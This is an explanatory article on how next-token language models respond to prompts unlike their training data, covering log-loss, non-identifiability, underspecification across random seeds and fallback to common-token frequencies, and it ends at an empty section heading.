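# How next-token predictors respond to prompts unlike anything in their training data

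## How a next-token predictor is trained, and what makes a prompt new

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers start with a neural network and a very large amount of existing text, and they adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts each next piece of that text as well as it can. A user can then give the trained model a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. Some prompts are unlike anything in the training text, such as a message in a home-made cipher or a string of symbols that no document ever contained. The developers never adjusted the weights on such prompts, but the model still produces output, which is often orderly. Explaining that output takes both mathematics and experiment, and both need a precise account of what training does and what "new" means.

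### Tokens and log-loss

A model predicts tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single bytes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. This may be part of why models miscount its letters. The Hugging Face tokenizers listed in *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) have vocabularies ranging from 32,016 tokens (Code Llama) to 262,144 (Gemma 3). Developers sometimes fix the vocabulary before they finish choosing the training text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee built its 200,000-token vocabulary from a sample of about 10 billion tokens while part of the final training text was still undecided. A vocabulary can therefore include under-trained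 tokens, which appear rarely or never in the training text.

For a text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This is an exact identity, so a model that supplies next-token probabilities has thereby supplied a probability for every possible document.

Training works by lowering the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1000 costs about ten. Theorists treat the training documents as draws from a probability distribution over documents, the training distribution $p$. If $q$ is the model's own distribution, the average loss per document is

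$$L(q)=-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The KL divergence is the extra log-loss from predicting with $q$ when the data come from $p$. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a different kind of predictive model, gives the usual interpretation of the divergence as the number of extra bits needed when a code is designed for the wrong distribution.

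*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the example context "The food was". If the next word were "delicious" half the time and "expensive" or "bland" a quarter of the time each (these numbers are invented), its entropy would be 1.5 bits. A model that assigned probabilities of 1/4 to "delicious", 1/4 to "expensive" and 1/2 to "bland" would have an average loss of 1.75 bits. The KL divergence would be the difference, 0.25 bits.

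KL divergence is never negative. With natural logarithms, $\log z\le z-1$, hence

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\le\sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)\le 0,$$

where the sums run over the texts that $p$ can produce, and equality holds only if $q$ matches $p$ on all of them. The entropy does not depend on the model. So the loss reaches its floor exactly when the model's conditional distribution (the probabilities of each continuation given the prompt) equals that of the training distribution, for every prompt that the training distribution can produce. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* adds that limits of optimization, data and expressive power keep real models from getting there.

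The qualification about which prompts the training distribution can produce matters a good deal. The divergence splits into one term for each prefix $c$, weighted by how often that prefix occurs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

The inner divergence compares next-token probabilities. A mismatch after a common prefix raises the loss substantially, but a mismatch of several bits after a prefix of probability $10^{-40}$ raises it too little to measure. After a prefix of probability zero, a mismatch adds nothing to the loss, and the proof that the loss leaves some responses undetermined starts from this fact.

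Developers measure the loss on documents they held back from training, and a low loss there requires one kind of generalization. A model that only recited its training documents would give probability zero to nearly every new document, so its log-loss would be infinite. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model never errs if the corpus is free of errors, but fails as an estimate of the distribution. A low loss on held-back documents is therefore good evidence that a model can handle new strings, as long as they come from the same distribution as the training data.

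### Base models and instruction-tuned models

All of this describes a base model, which is trained only on next-token prediction. The chatbots most people use are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained a base model further to answer requests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an example of this process. The developers trained the two base models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. They then trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first on chosen examples and then with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. Finally, they trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

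The later stages of training change what the model is trained to do. Training on chosen examples typically still uses log-loss, but on a new and much narrower distribution, and reinforcement learning does not train the model to match any distribution of existing text. The change is visible in the model's calibration, which is good if, for example, answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives calibration from log-loss training, for prompts from the training distribution, and finds no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning. This fits OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

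If a chatbot responds to gibberish by asking what the user meant, it probably learned that response in the later stages of training, so it reveals little about next-token prediction. Experiments on base models are better evidence where they exist.

### Why almost every long prompt is new

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible strings of 20 tokens. Training sets contain roughly $10^{13}$ tokens. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) was trained on about 12.5 trillion, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) cites a figure of 36 trillion for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. A corpus of $10^{13}$ tokens contains at most $10^{13}$ different strings of 20 tokens, so it covers at most about one in every $10^{81}$ possible strings of that length.

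Nearly all of those strings are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens make a sensible continuation at each step, there are $10^{20}$ sensible strings, ten million for every one that the corpus could hold. Famous quotations and software licences recur word for word, but most long prompts that a person types have no exact match in the corpus.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next item drawn will be one not yet in the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The same reasoning applies to strings of tokens. Most 20-token strings in ordinary prose presumably occur only once in the training text, so most of those in the next document will be new too.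 Turing's method estimates the total probability of unseen items, but not what should follow any particular one.

If a prompt counted as new whenever it had no exact match in the training data, almost any email would be new. Probability under the training distribution is a better test, but every long string is improbable. If each step has ten equally likely continuations, an ordinary sentence of 20 tokens has a probability of around $10^{-20}$. A prompt should therefore count as new only if it is far less probable than ordinary text of the same length.

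### Three grades of novelty

"The plumber from Ghent left his second-best trumpet on the 8.14 to Ostend" has probably never appeared in print. Its words and most of its short phrases are common, and it is about as probable as expected for a sentence of its length. This is the mildest form of novelty, a new string built from familiar parts. The training distribution produces such strings constantly, and the loss on held-out documents measures how well a model handles them.

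Other prompts have a vanishingly small probability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on the rules of small invented languages, and its searches for strings such as "qwkzjx" in training data returned no matches. A web page could contain "qwkzjx", but it is very unlikely to. As a simpler check, the study also counted tokens, because tokenizers give common text short encodings. The correct answers for about half of the rules needed more tokens than typical English prose of the same length, an indirect sign that the answers are unfamiliar. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also assign a vanishingly small probability to a more ordinary-looking prompt, a series of worked examples followed by a question. Performing a task from such examples, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

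The clearest example of a prompt with probability exactly zero is artificial. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No such string can begin with "abaa". The probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability of the prompt followed by that continuation, divided by the probability of the prompt. Here that is 0/0, so the training distribution doesn't define a correct continuation. Exact zeros are harder to find in real text, because the web contains so many kinds of mistakes, but some models have vocabulary entries that never occur. The developers of one Qwen model padded its list of 248,077 tokens to 248,320 rows, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* points out that the 243 extra rows can never occur in any text.

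An out-of-distribution prompt is one whose probability under the training distribution is zero or vanishingly small. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a prompt qualifies, because nobody has the full training distribution and a string can be missing from a finite corpus whether or not it is out of distribution. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) concede in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* that for complex real data even defining what is out of distribution "is not obvious", and they too work with artificial languages. Guessing what is rare in the training data is unreliable. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be unlikely in training data, which seems doubtful given how old the riddle is.

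### How much of a model's output is new

Researchers have measured novelty mostly in what models write, usually by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure, which is the share of n-grams in a model's output that do not appear in its training text. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) used an index called Rusty-DAWG to extend the analysis to the probability that models assign to n-grams from the training text. Later researchers took from that work the rule of thumb that almost no n-grams shorter than four are new and almost all longer than six are.

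*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the range in between. The researchers gave open models 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with odd tools. They included five worked examples in each prompt for the base models, which do not reliably follow instructions. They then looked up each output's n-grams in the model's training data. For Pythia-12B, a base model with 12 billion weights, the shares of unseen n-grams were as follows.

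| Text | 4-grams | 5-grams | 6-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, story endings | 25.6% | 53.2% | 76.7% |
| Pythia-12B, lines of poetry | 29.0% | 57.3% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-12B, tool problems | 38.7% | 66.7% | 86.6% |
| Reference solutions to the tool problems | 48.2% | 74.8% | 90.5% |

More than half of the five-grams in the model's output do not appear in its training text. On the tool problems, its output was more formulaic than the reference solutions, but the gap shrinks for longer n-grams.

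Exact matching overstates a model's novelty, however, because it counts a paraphrase as new. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, compared novels with text from OLMo Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and counted the words that fall outside any matching run of 11 or more words. The novels scored 3.7% higher when only exact matches counted, and 16.3% higher when close paraphrases counted too. Exact matching can still reveal unexpected overlap with the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open instruction-tuned model within seconds. In one correct solution to a competition problem, the line that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears word for word in the training data. They warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

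Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared texts by meaning instead of by exact matching. They converted the whole training corpus of SmolLM, a family of small open models, into numerical representations of meaning, found the passages nearest to each output, and divided the similarity by that of human text from outside the corpus. A score of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as that human text is. When SmolLM models continued real Reddit posts and scientific papers, they scored about 1, and the newer SmolLM2 models scored slightly higher. With no prompt to continue, both families produced text closer to the corpus.

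Studies disagree about whether instruction tuning makes output more novel. Padmakumar and colleagues and Davydov and colleagues find that it does, while Lu and colleagues find that a common form of it lowers their originality index by 30.1% on average. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the choice of corpus explains the difference, since they searched the models' own training data and Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection. Running the same outputs against both would test this explanation. A high novelty score can also reflect an error. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, an instruction-tuned SmolLM2 replied that it can block the digestive system. That answer scored 0.51, which counts as very novel, but the benchmark's reference answer is that gum passes through.

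These figures show that base models routinely write strings that are absent from their training text. But most of the prompts were ordinary, such as story openings and forum posts, so the figures provide evidence about the mildest degree of novelty and almost none about prompts with near-zero or zero probability.

There are four main views on how a model responds to new prompts. Reizinger and colleagues hold that training doesn't determine the response, so it depends on what the network design and the optimizer happen to favour. A second view is that the model falls back on common text, and its output moves towards overall token frequencies as the prompt becomes less informative. A third, which draws on work by Xie and colleagues (2022) on in-context learning, is that the model treats the prompt as an instance of the nearest task in its training data. Mészáros and colleagues propose that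 a rational predictor would extend the simplest rule that fits the training data, and they report signs of a similar tendency in transformers.

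## The view that training leaves the response open

Much of the theory of deep learning tries to explain why a network that fits its training data also does well on held-out data from the same source. Reizinger and colleagues instead assume that a language model has reached the lowest possible loss on held-out text. They conclude that this implies nothing about its behaviour on prompts that the training distribution cannot produce.

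### Two perfect models that disagree

Their example is the language $a^nb^n$, on which they trained their small transformer. Two rules define it: each string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. To make the probabilities definite, suppose that $n$ is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

After a run of a's, a perfect predictor for this language gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to a b. After the first b, it gives probability 1 to b until there are as many b's as a's, and then probability 1 to the end of the document. Its average loss is 2 bits per document, which equals the entropy of the training distribution, so its KL divergence from that distribution is zero.

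Two models can both follow this recipe on every prompt that can begin a legal string and still differ on "abaa", which already breaks the rule about order. The balancing model adds "bb" and ends, which brings both counts to three. The stopping model ends at once, leaving three a's and one b.

| Prompt | Probability of the prompt | Correct next token | Balancing model | Stopping model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
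| aa | 1/2 | a or b, equally likely | a or b, equally likely | a or b, equally likely |
| aab | 1/4 | b | b | b |
| aabb | 1/4 | end | end | end |
| abaa | 0 | undefined | b, then b, then end | end |

The loss on the document "aabb" is the sum of five terms, one for each prediction: a at the start, a after "a", b after "aa", b after "aab", and the end after "aabb". Every prompt in that sum can begin a legal string, and the same is true of every other document in the language. Since "abaa" can't begin a legal string, the loss never includes the model's response to it. A larger training set wouldn't change this, because it would contain only more legal strings.

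The two models assign the same probability to every complete string. Both give "abaabb" a probability of zero, because both give zero probability to an a after "ab", and the probabilities of all later letters are multiplied by that zero. The models differ only when a user types "abaa" and the model has to continue it.

Probability theory's convention for this situation is that conditional distributions on events of probability zero may be chosen arbitrarily. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states this convention alongside the chain rule for KL divergence. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) avoids the choice by defining completions only for prefixes with positive probability. Although the choice doesn't affect the result of a proof, in a language model it determines the text that the user sees.

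Real networks differ slightly from this picture because their output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. A trained transformer will therefore put a little probability on "a" after "ab", which slightly raises its loss. Its continuation of "abaa" still has no effect on the loss.

Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that different hypotheses (complete rules for predicting continuations) reach the same loss, so no amount of data can tell them apart. According to Mészáros and colleagues, researchers would prefer that only one model reach the minimum test loss, because they could then work out its properties without training it. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is well known, and present their contribution as explaining what it means for language models.

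### Prompts that are merely rare

One objection is that real text is much messier than $a^nb^n$, so perhaps every finite string has some positive probability of appearing on the web. Reizinger and colleagues accept that strict non-identifiability would then disappear, because only one set of responses would reach the minimum loss.

But many other sets of responses come extremely close. Consider a family of prompts with a total probability of $10^{-12}$ per document, such as messages in one particular home-made cipher. Suppose someone alters a perfect model so that its completions of these prompts cost an extra 100 nats each. (A nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) That is a drastic change, since the altered model now gives the real continuation about $10^{-43}$ times its former probability. The average loss per document rises by

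$$10^{-12}\times 100 = 10^{-10}\ \text{nats}.$$

A training set of 10 billion documents would contain 0.01 such prompts on average. So at least 99 out of 100 training sets of that size would contain none, and both models would have exactly the same loss on them.

The objection succeeds when these prompts are common enough. If their total probability were $10^{-6}$, the same training set would contain about 10,000 of them, and training could correct bad responses to them. Whether the loss constrains a response therefore depends on how often similar prompts occur.

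Reizinger and colleagues define a weaker notion for such cases. A property of a distribution $p$ is ε-non-identifiable if there is a distribution $q$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$$

that lacks the property. In the cipher example, sensible completion of the cipher messages is ε-non-identifiable for $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$. The definition is easy to satisfy. It requires only that one suitable $q$ exists, and it leaves open whether training would ever arrive at it.

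### Worked examples in the prompt

They apply the definition to in-context learning, using the setting of Xie and colleagues (2022), in which each document has a hidden concept, such as the nationality of famous people. The concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of $n$ pairs of inputs and answers ("Gandhi was", "Indian"; "Jefferson was", "American"), with a separator token between pairs, followed by a new input. Xie and colleagues proved that, given certain assumptions and enough examples, the most probable next token under the training distribution is the right answer.

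According to Reizinger and colleagues' proposition, a model can come arbitrarily close to this distribution and still get the answer wrong. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a number $n_1$ such that, for every $n\ge n_1$, some distribution $q_n$ satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_n)\le\varepsilon$ but its most probable token after $n$ examples is a wrong answer.

The proof constructs $q_n$ directly. It copies $p$ everywhere except at the final answer of a prompt with $n$ examples. If the right answer has probability $a_1$ there and the runner-up has probability $a_2$, then $q_n$ gives them

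$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}-\frac{\delta}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}+\frac{\delta}{2}$$

for some small $\delta$. The total stays the same, but the runner-up now wins. The right answer loses at most about half its probability, so the extra loss on such a document is at most about $\log 2$. Documents with this format are also rare. If the chance of moving to a separator at any step is below some constant $c<1$, the chance that separators turn up in all $n$ required places is at most $c^n$. Together these facts give

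$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_n)\le\log\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\delta}\right)c^n,$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With $c=1/2$ and 30 examples, the bound is about $6\times10^{-10}$ nats.

The proposition as stated uses a different altered distribution for each number of examples, but a single distribution can fail for every number from 30 upwards. The bounds for the individual numbers form a geometric series, and with $c=1/2$ their sum is only twice the bound for 30.

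The factor $c^n$ is the part of the argument that fits real language models least well. A web page that already has 20 quiz questions with their answers probably has a twenty-first, so long lists of examples are likely to be much more common in real text than in this setting. The proposition also concerns only what is possible, and real models do learn in context. Reizinger and colleagues note that even fairly small transformers learn in context, although their loss is at best near the minimum. They conclude that something besides the loss must favour models with this ability.

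### An experiment with a small transformer

They tested the argument by training a small transformer, with five layers and a width of 10, on $a^nb^n$ strings of up to 256 letters. They then prompted it with all 256 possible sequences of eight a's and b's. Only five of these can begin a legal string, so the other 251 are out of distribution. No completion can fix the order of the letters in those 251 prompts, but it can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. They use the term "rule extrapolation" for cases where the model continues to follow one rule of the training data after the prompt has broken another.

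Besides ordinary training, two variants added a loss term on completions of out-of-distribution prompts. The extra examples had one letter too many of one kind in adversarial training and equal numbers of each letter in oracle training. The added term applied only to the completions, so the models never learned to produce the illegal prompts.

| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Prompts completed with equal numbers | Range across runs |
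|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 ± 0.0011 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 ± 0.0009 | 0% | 0% in every run |
| Oracle | 0.0199 ± 0.0003 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

Reizinger and colleagues describe the three losses as the same. The losses are close, although the gap between the adversarial and oracle averages is more than twice the spread between runs. That gap is still tiny compared with the range of behaviour, from never obeying the rule to obeying it on most prompts.

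The adversarial and oracle models show that networks with nearly equal loss can behave in opposite ways, but because both had extra training data, they don't show that ordinary training would produce either. The 20 ordinary runs are better evidence on that point. They differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices, yet the best run followed the rule almost twice as often as the worst.

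The paper compares the 43.7% with a chance level of zero, because the untrained network never obeyed the rule, but 27% is a better baseline. Of the 251 prompts, 69 already contain four a's and four b's, so a model that always stopped immediately would score 27%. Even the worst ordinary run beat that, so the models probably learned something about equal numbers that carries over to illegal prompts, but less than a comparison with zero suggests.

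The loss also doesn't determine a model's internal workings. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose outputs are almost the same but whose internal representations are very different. Such differences can affect the results of further training. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), who embedded a small transformer in a larger one while preserving the small one's outputs. Ordinary training of the larger network led to a different solution with the same loss, but after further training on particular tasks, the accuracies of the two differed by 10%. Two base models that respond identically to every prompt could therefore respond differently after being trained into chatbots.

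### Underspecification in other kinds of model

The general point predates the debate about language models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people $I$ in a population of $N$ changes at the rate

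$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D},$$

where $S$ is the number still susceptible, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. The early data reveal that difference and nothing else. Take an illness that lasts one day with $\beta=1.3$ per day, and another that lasts 20 days with $\beta=0.35$. (These numbers are invented.) Both grow at 0.3 per day, so their early case counts look the same. But if nobody intervenes, the one-day illness peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the 20-day illness with about 58%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure started.

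They also offer a way to recognise underspecification. Models that differ only in their random seed should disagree with each other if the training data left the matter open, but should all go wrong in the same way if they learned the wrong lesson from the data.

D'Amour and colleagues found such disagreement in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They trained five copies on the same text with different random seeds, then made 20 models from each copy by training it further to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models scored about equally well on this task, between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how closely each model's association of professions with men or women followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's score on the main task was a poor predictor of its correlation.

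Comparable evidence for base models that predict the next token comes mostly from ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models that differed only in random seed, at sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. They measured the average KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions on held-out text. For a period early in training, the predictions diverged even as each model's loss kept falling. The larger models' predictions later became more similar again, while the smallest models' predictions ended up about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed well on frequent tokens, but on infrequent ones they agreed less at the end of training than at the beginning, when every model gave nearly equal probability to every token.

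One would expect this if the loss constrains common cases more tightly than rare ones. But the rare tokens were the ones to be predicted, and the prompts were ordinary documents, so the result is only indirect evidence about strange prompts. *PolyPythias* (2025), which presents the full set of 50 training runs, emphasises that training went much the same way whatever the seed, apart from a few outliers.

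Random seeds can affect accuracy much more on data from outside the training distribution than on familiar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the starting weights or the order of the training data did not affect accuracy on familiar data, but it often shifted accuracy on out-of-distribution data by at least 10%, and in the most extreme case by more than 90%.

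### Why the response need not be random

The derivation does not show that a model responds to new prompts at random. It treats the response to each prompt as a separate quantity that can take any value, which would be accurate for a lookup table with one row for each prompt. Training such a table on $a^nb^n$ would leave the row for "abaa" at its starting values.

A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that improves its prediction after "aab" also changes its response to "abaa". In the experiment with the small transformer, for example, ordinary training raised the rate of rule extrapolation from zero to 43.7%, although no training string began with any of the test prompts.

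Reizinger and colleagues attribute the increase to inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture, the optimizer or the order of learning favours one hypothesis over others that fit equally well. They compare it to a prior distribution over models, since training reaches some of the equally good solutions more often than others. The view that models extend the simplest rule is a proposal about what that prior is. A property that the loss leaves open might still be settled by which solutions the optimizer can reach. They also suggest that non-identifiability can be useful. People rarely use language models just to continue documents, so a low loss is not quite what they want, and a helpful inductive bias can supply some of what the loss leaves out.

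If inductive biases differed greatly between training setups, models trained on the same data to the same loss should often behave differently on new tasks. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found little sign of this in more than 6,000 saved versions of base models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, such as tests of common sense and school science. Changing the training data substantially altered the relationship between the two losses. Changing model size or optimizer settings had little or no effect, and even switching to a very different architecture had only a limited effect. They infer that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform about equally well on such tasks, and suggest that common training setups may have very similar inductive biases.

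This is good evidence that responses are far from arbitrary in practice. It is compatible with the mathematics, which concerns what the loss alone can guarantee, and the two papers share an author, Wieland Brendel. But the benchmark questions were in ordinary English, and two models with the same average loss can still disagree about individual questions. Neither the agreement between training setups nor its limits have much bearing on a prompt like "abaa", where the 20 ordinary runs of the small transformer ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%.

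## The view that models fall back on common text

If the loss doesn't determine how a model responds to an unfamiliar prompt, the frequency of words in ordinary text might. On this view, a model uses the prompt as far as it has learned to, and otherwise relies on how common words are overall. The prompt "The capital of France is" leaves little doubt about the next word, but a string of unknown symbols gives the model almost nothing to go on, so its output shifts towards words that are common everywhere.

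*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the stranger the input to a neural network of any kind, the closer its prediction comes to the best one it could make without seeing the input. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to whole answers. The less a model has learned about how the answer depends on the prompt, the more its choice depends on how probable the answer is as a piece of text. The two versions can predict different outputs, because a famous quotation is a common text that may contain uncommon words.

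### The best prediction without context

Suppose a model had to give the same distribution $q$ after every prompt. If token $v$ makes up a share $f(v)$ of the training text, the average loss per token would be

$$-\sum_v f(v)\log q(v)=H(f)+\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,q).$$

The divergence is smallest when $q=f$, so the model does best by predicting the marginal distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency.

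With three tokens of frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the marginal distribution has a loss of 0.80 nats, and a uniform guess has a loss of 1.10. A model that gave the most common token a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each would have a loss of 1.40, because its loss would be high whenever one of the other two appeared.

The same derivation applies to a model that can detect only one feature of the prompt. If it detects only that the text is French, its best prediction is the token frequencies of French text. There are therefore many possible fallbacks, depending on how much of the prompt the model can still use.

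The marginal distribution of tokens, meaning how often each appears in the training data overall, is the best constant prediction on average over that data. This doesn't explain why a network that normally uses context would stop using it on a strange prompt, where its response has little or no effect on the training loss. The marginal distribution may also predict poorly on such prompts. A web page that opens with a long message in cipher may well continue in cipher, and the word "the" would then be rare. The view needs a mechanism that makes unfamiliar prompts lose their influence on the prediction.

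### How an unfamiliar input could lose its influence

Kang and colleagues offer one explanation for why models might fall back on common text. Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then adds constants called biases, which are the same for every input. Training inputs produce internal representations that mostly point in the few directions to which the weight matrices respond strongly. Unfamiliar inputs produce representations that lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller numbers. This shrinkage builds up over several layers until the biases largely determine the output.

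Suppose the last layer's biases are the logarithms of the three frequencies above, and the network turns its final scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The score increases in this example are invented. A familiar input that adds 4 to the second token's score raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.93. If an unfamiliar input adds only 1, the second token's probability is 0.40, and the most common token is again the most likely, at 0.52. If an input adds nothing to any score, the probabilities equal the frequencies, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

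Kang and colleagues tested networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank. The biases alone would produce an output close to the best constant prediction. For a simplified type of network, they also prove that training favours weight matrices that respond to very few directions, and that representations outside those directions lead to small outputs.

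They then checked the pattern on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do so, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the best constant prediction. Some of the networks predicted a range of values instead of a label, and their ranges became wider on unfamiliar inputs, as the best constant prediction requires. This is evidence against the explanation that networks simply produce smaller numbers on strange inputs.

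None of these networks predicts the next token. The only text model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which classified Amazon reviews. To increase the shift from the training data, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone could have moved the predictions towards the overall label frequencies. Large language models also rescale their final representation before calculating scores, which may cancel out the effect of a smaller signal. However, the pattern held in small image networks with that kind of rescaling.

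Some unfamiliar inputs did not follow this pattern. When the researchers altered digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved further from the best constant prediction, and the internal signal grew. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved as expected when the images were blurred, but speckled noise had the opposite effect and made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an input can be very unfamiliar as a whole and still contain something the network responds to strongly.

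Even where the pattern holds, the fallback may not be cautious. In another experiment, networks could earn 1 point for the right label, lose 4 for a wrong one, or abstain and score 0. With ten equally common labels, choosing one without looking at the image loses an average of 3.5 points ($0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$), so the best constant choice is to abstain. Networks trained to predict the points abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, trained only to name the label, almost never abstained. For a base model, the best constant prediction is common text, which seldom includes statements of ignorance.

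### Neurons that adjust for token frequency

More direct evidence about next-token prediction comes from the inside of base models. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights and the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They found neurons (single units inside a layer) that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If a model would otherwise give token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, such a neuron changes it to

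$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)\,f(v)^{\alpha}}{\sum_w p(w)\,f(w)^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how active the neuron is. A positive $\alpha$ favours common tokens and a negative one favours rare tokens.

To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues held each neuron in turn at its average activity and measured the change in the loss. They then repeated this while preventing any change along the direction that corresponds to token frequency. If much of the effect disappeared, the neuron had been affecting the loss through token frequency.

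When the best-studied of these neurons, in the smaller Pythia model, becomes more active, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which brings the output closer to the marginal distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the marginal distribution means making those tokens less likely.

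The same models also contain neurons that lower confidence without favouring common tokens. These neurons lengthen the final representation in directions that barely affect the scores, so all the scores shrink together when the model rescales the representation. On its own, this moves the output towards equal probabilities. In GPT-2, these neurons affected the distance to the marginal distribution much more than the token-frequency neurons did, so the token-frequency mechanism may be a minor one in some models.

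Stolfo and colleagues also found that the less confident the smaller Pythia model's prediction was, the closer it tended to be to the marginal distribution, which they describe as the model's default when it is very uncertain. But their text came from an ordinary web collection, and ordinary text has many places where almost anything could follow, such as the start of a sentence. Even a perfect predictor would give a broad distribution there, probably one resembling overall token frequencies. The correlation therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar prompts push predictions toward the marginal distribution. Repeating the measurement on increasingly strange prompts would be a better test.

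### Common tasks and common answers

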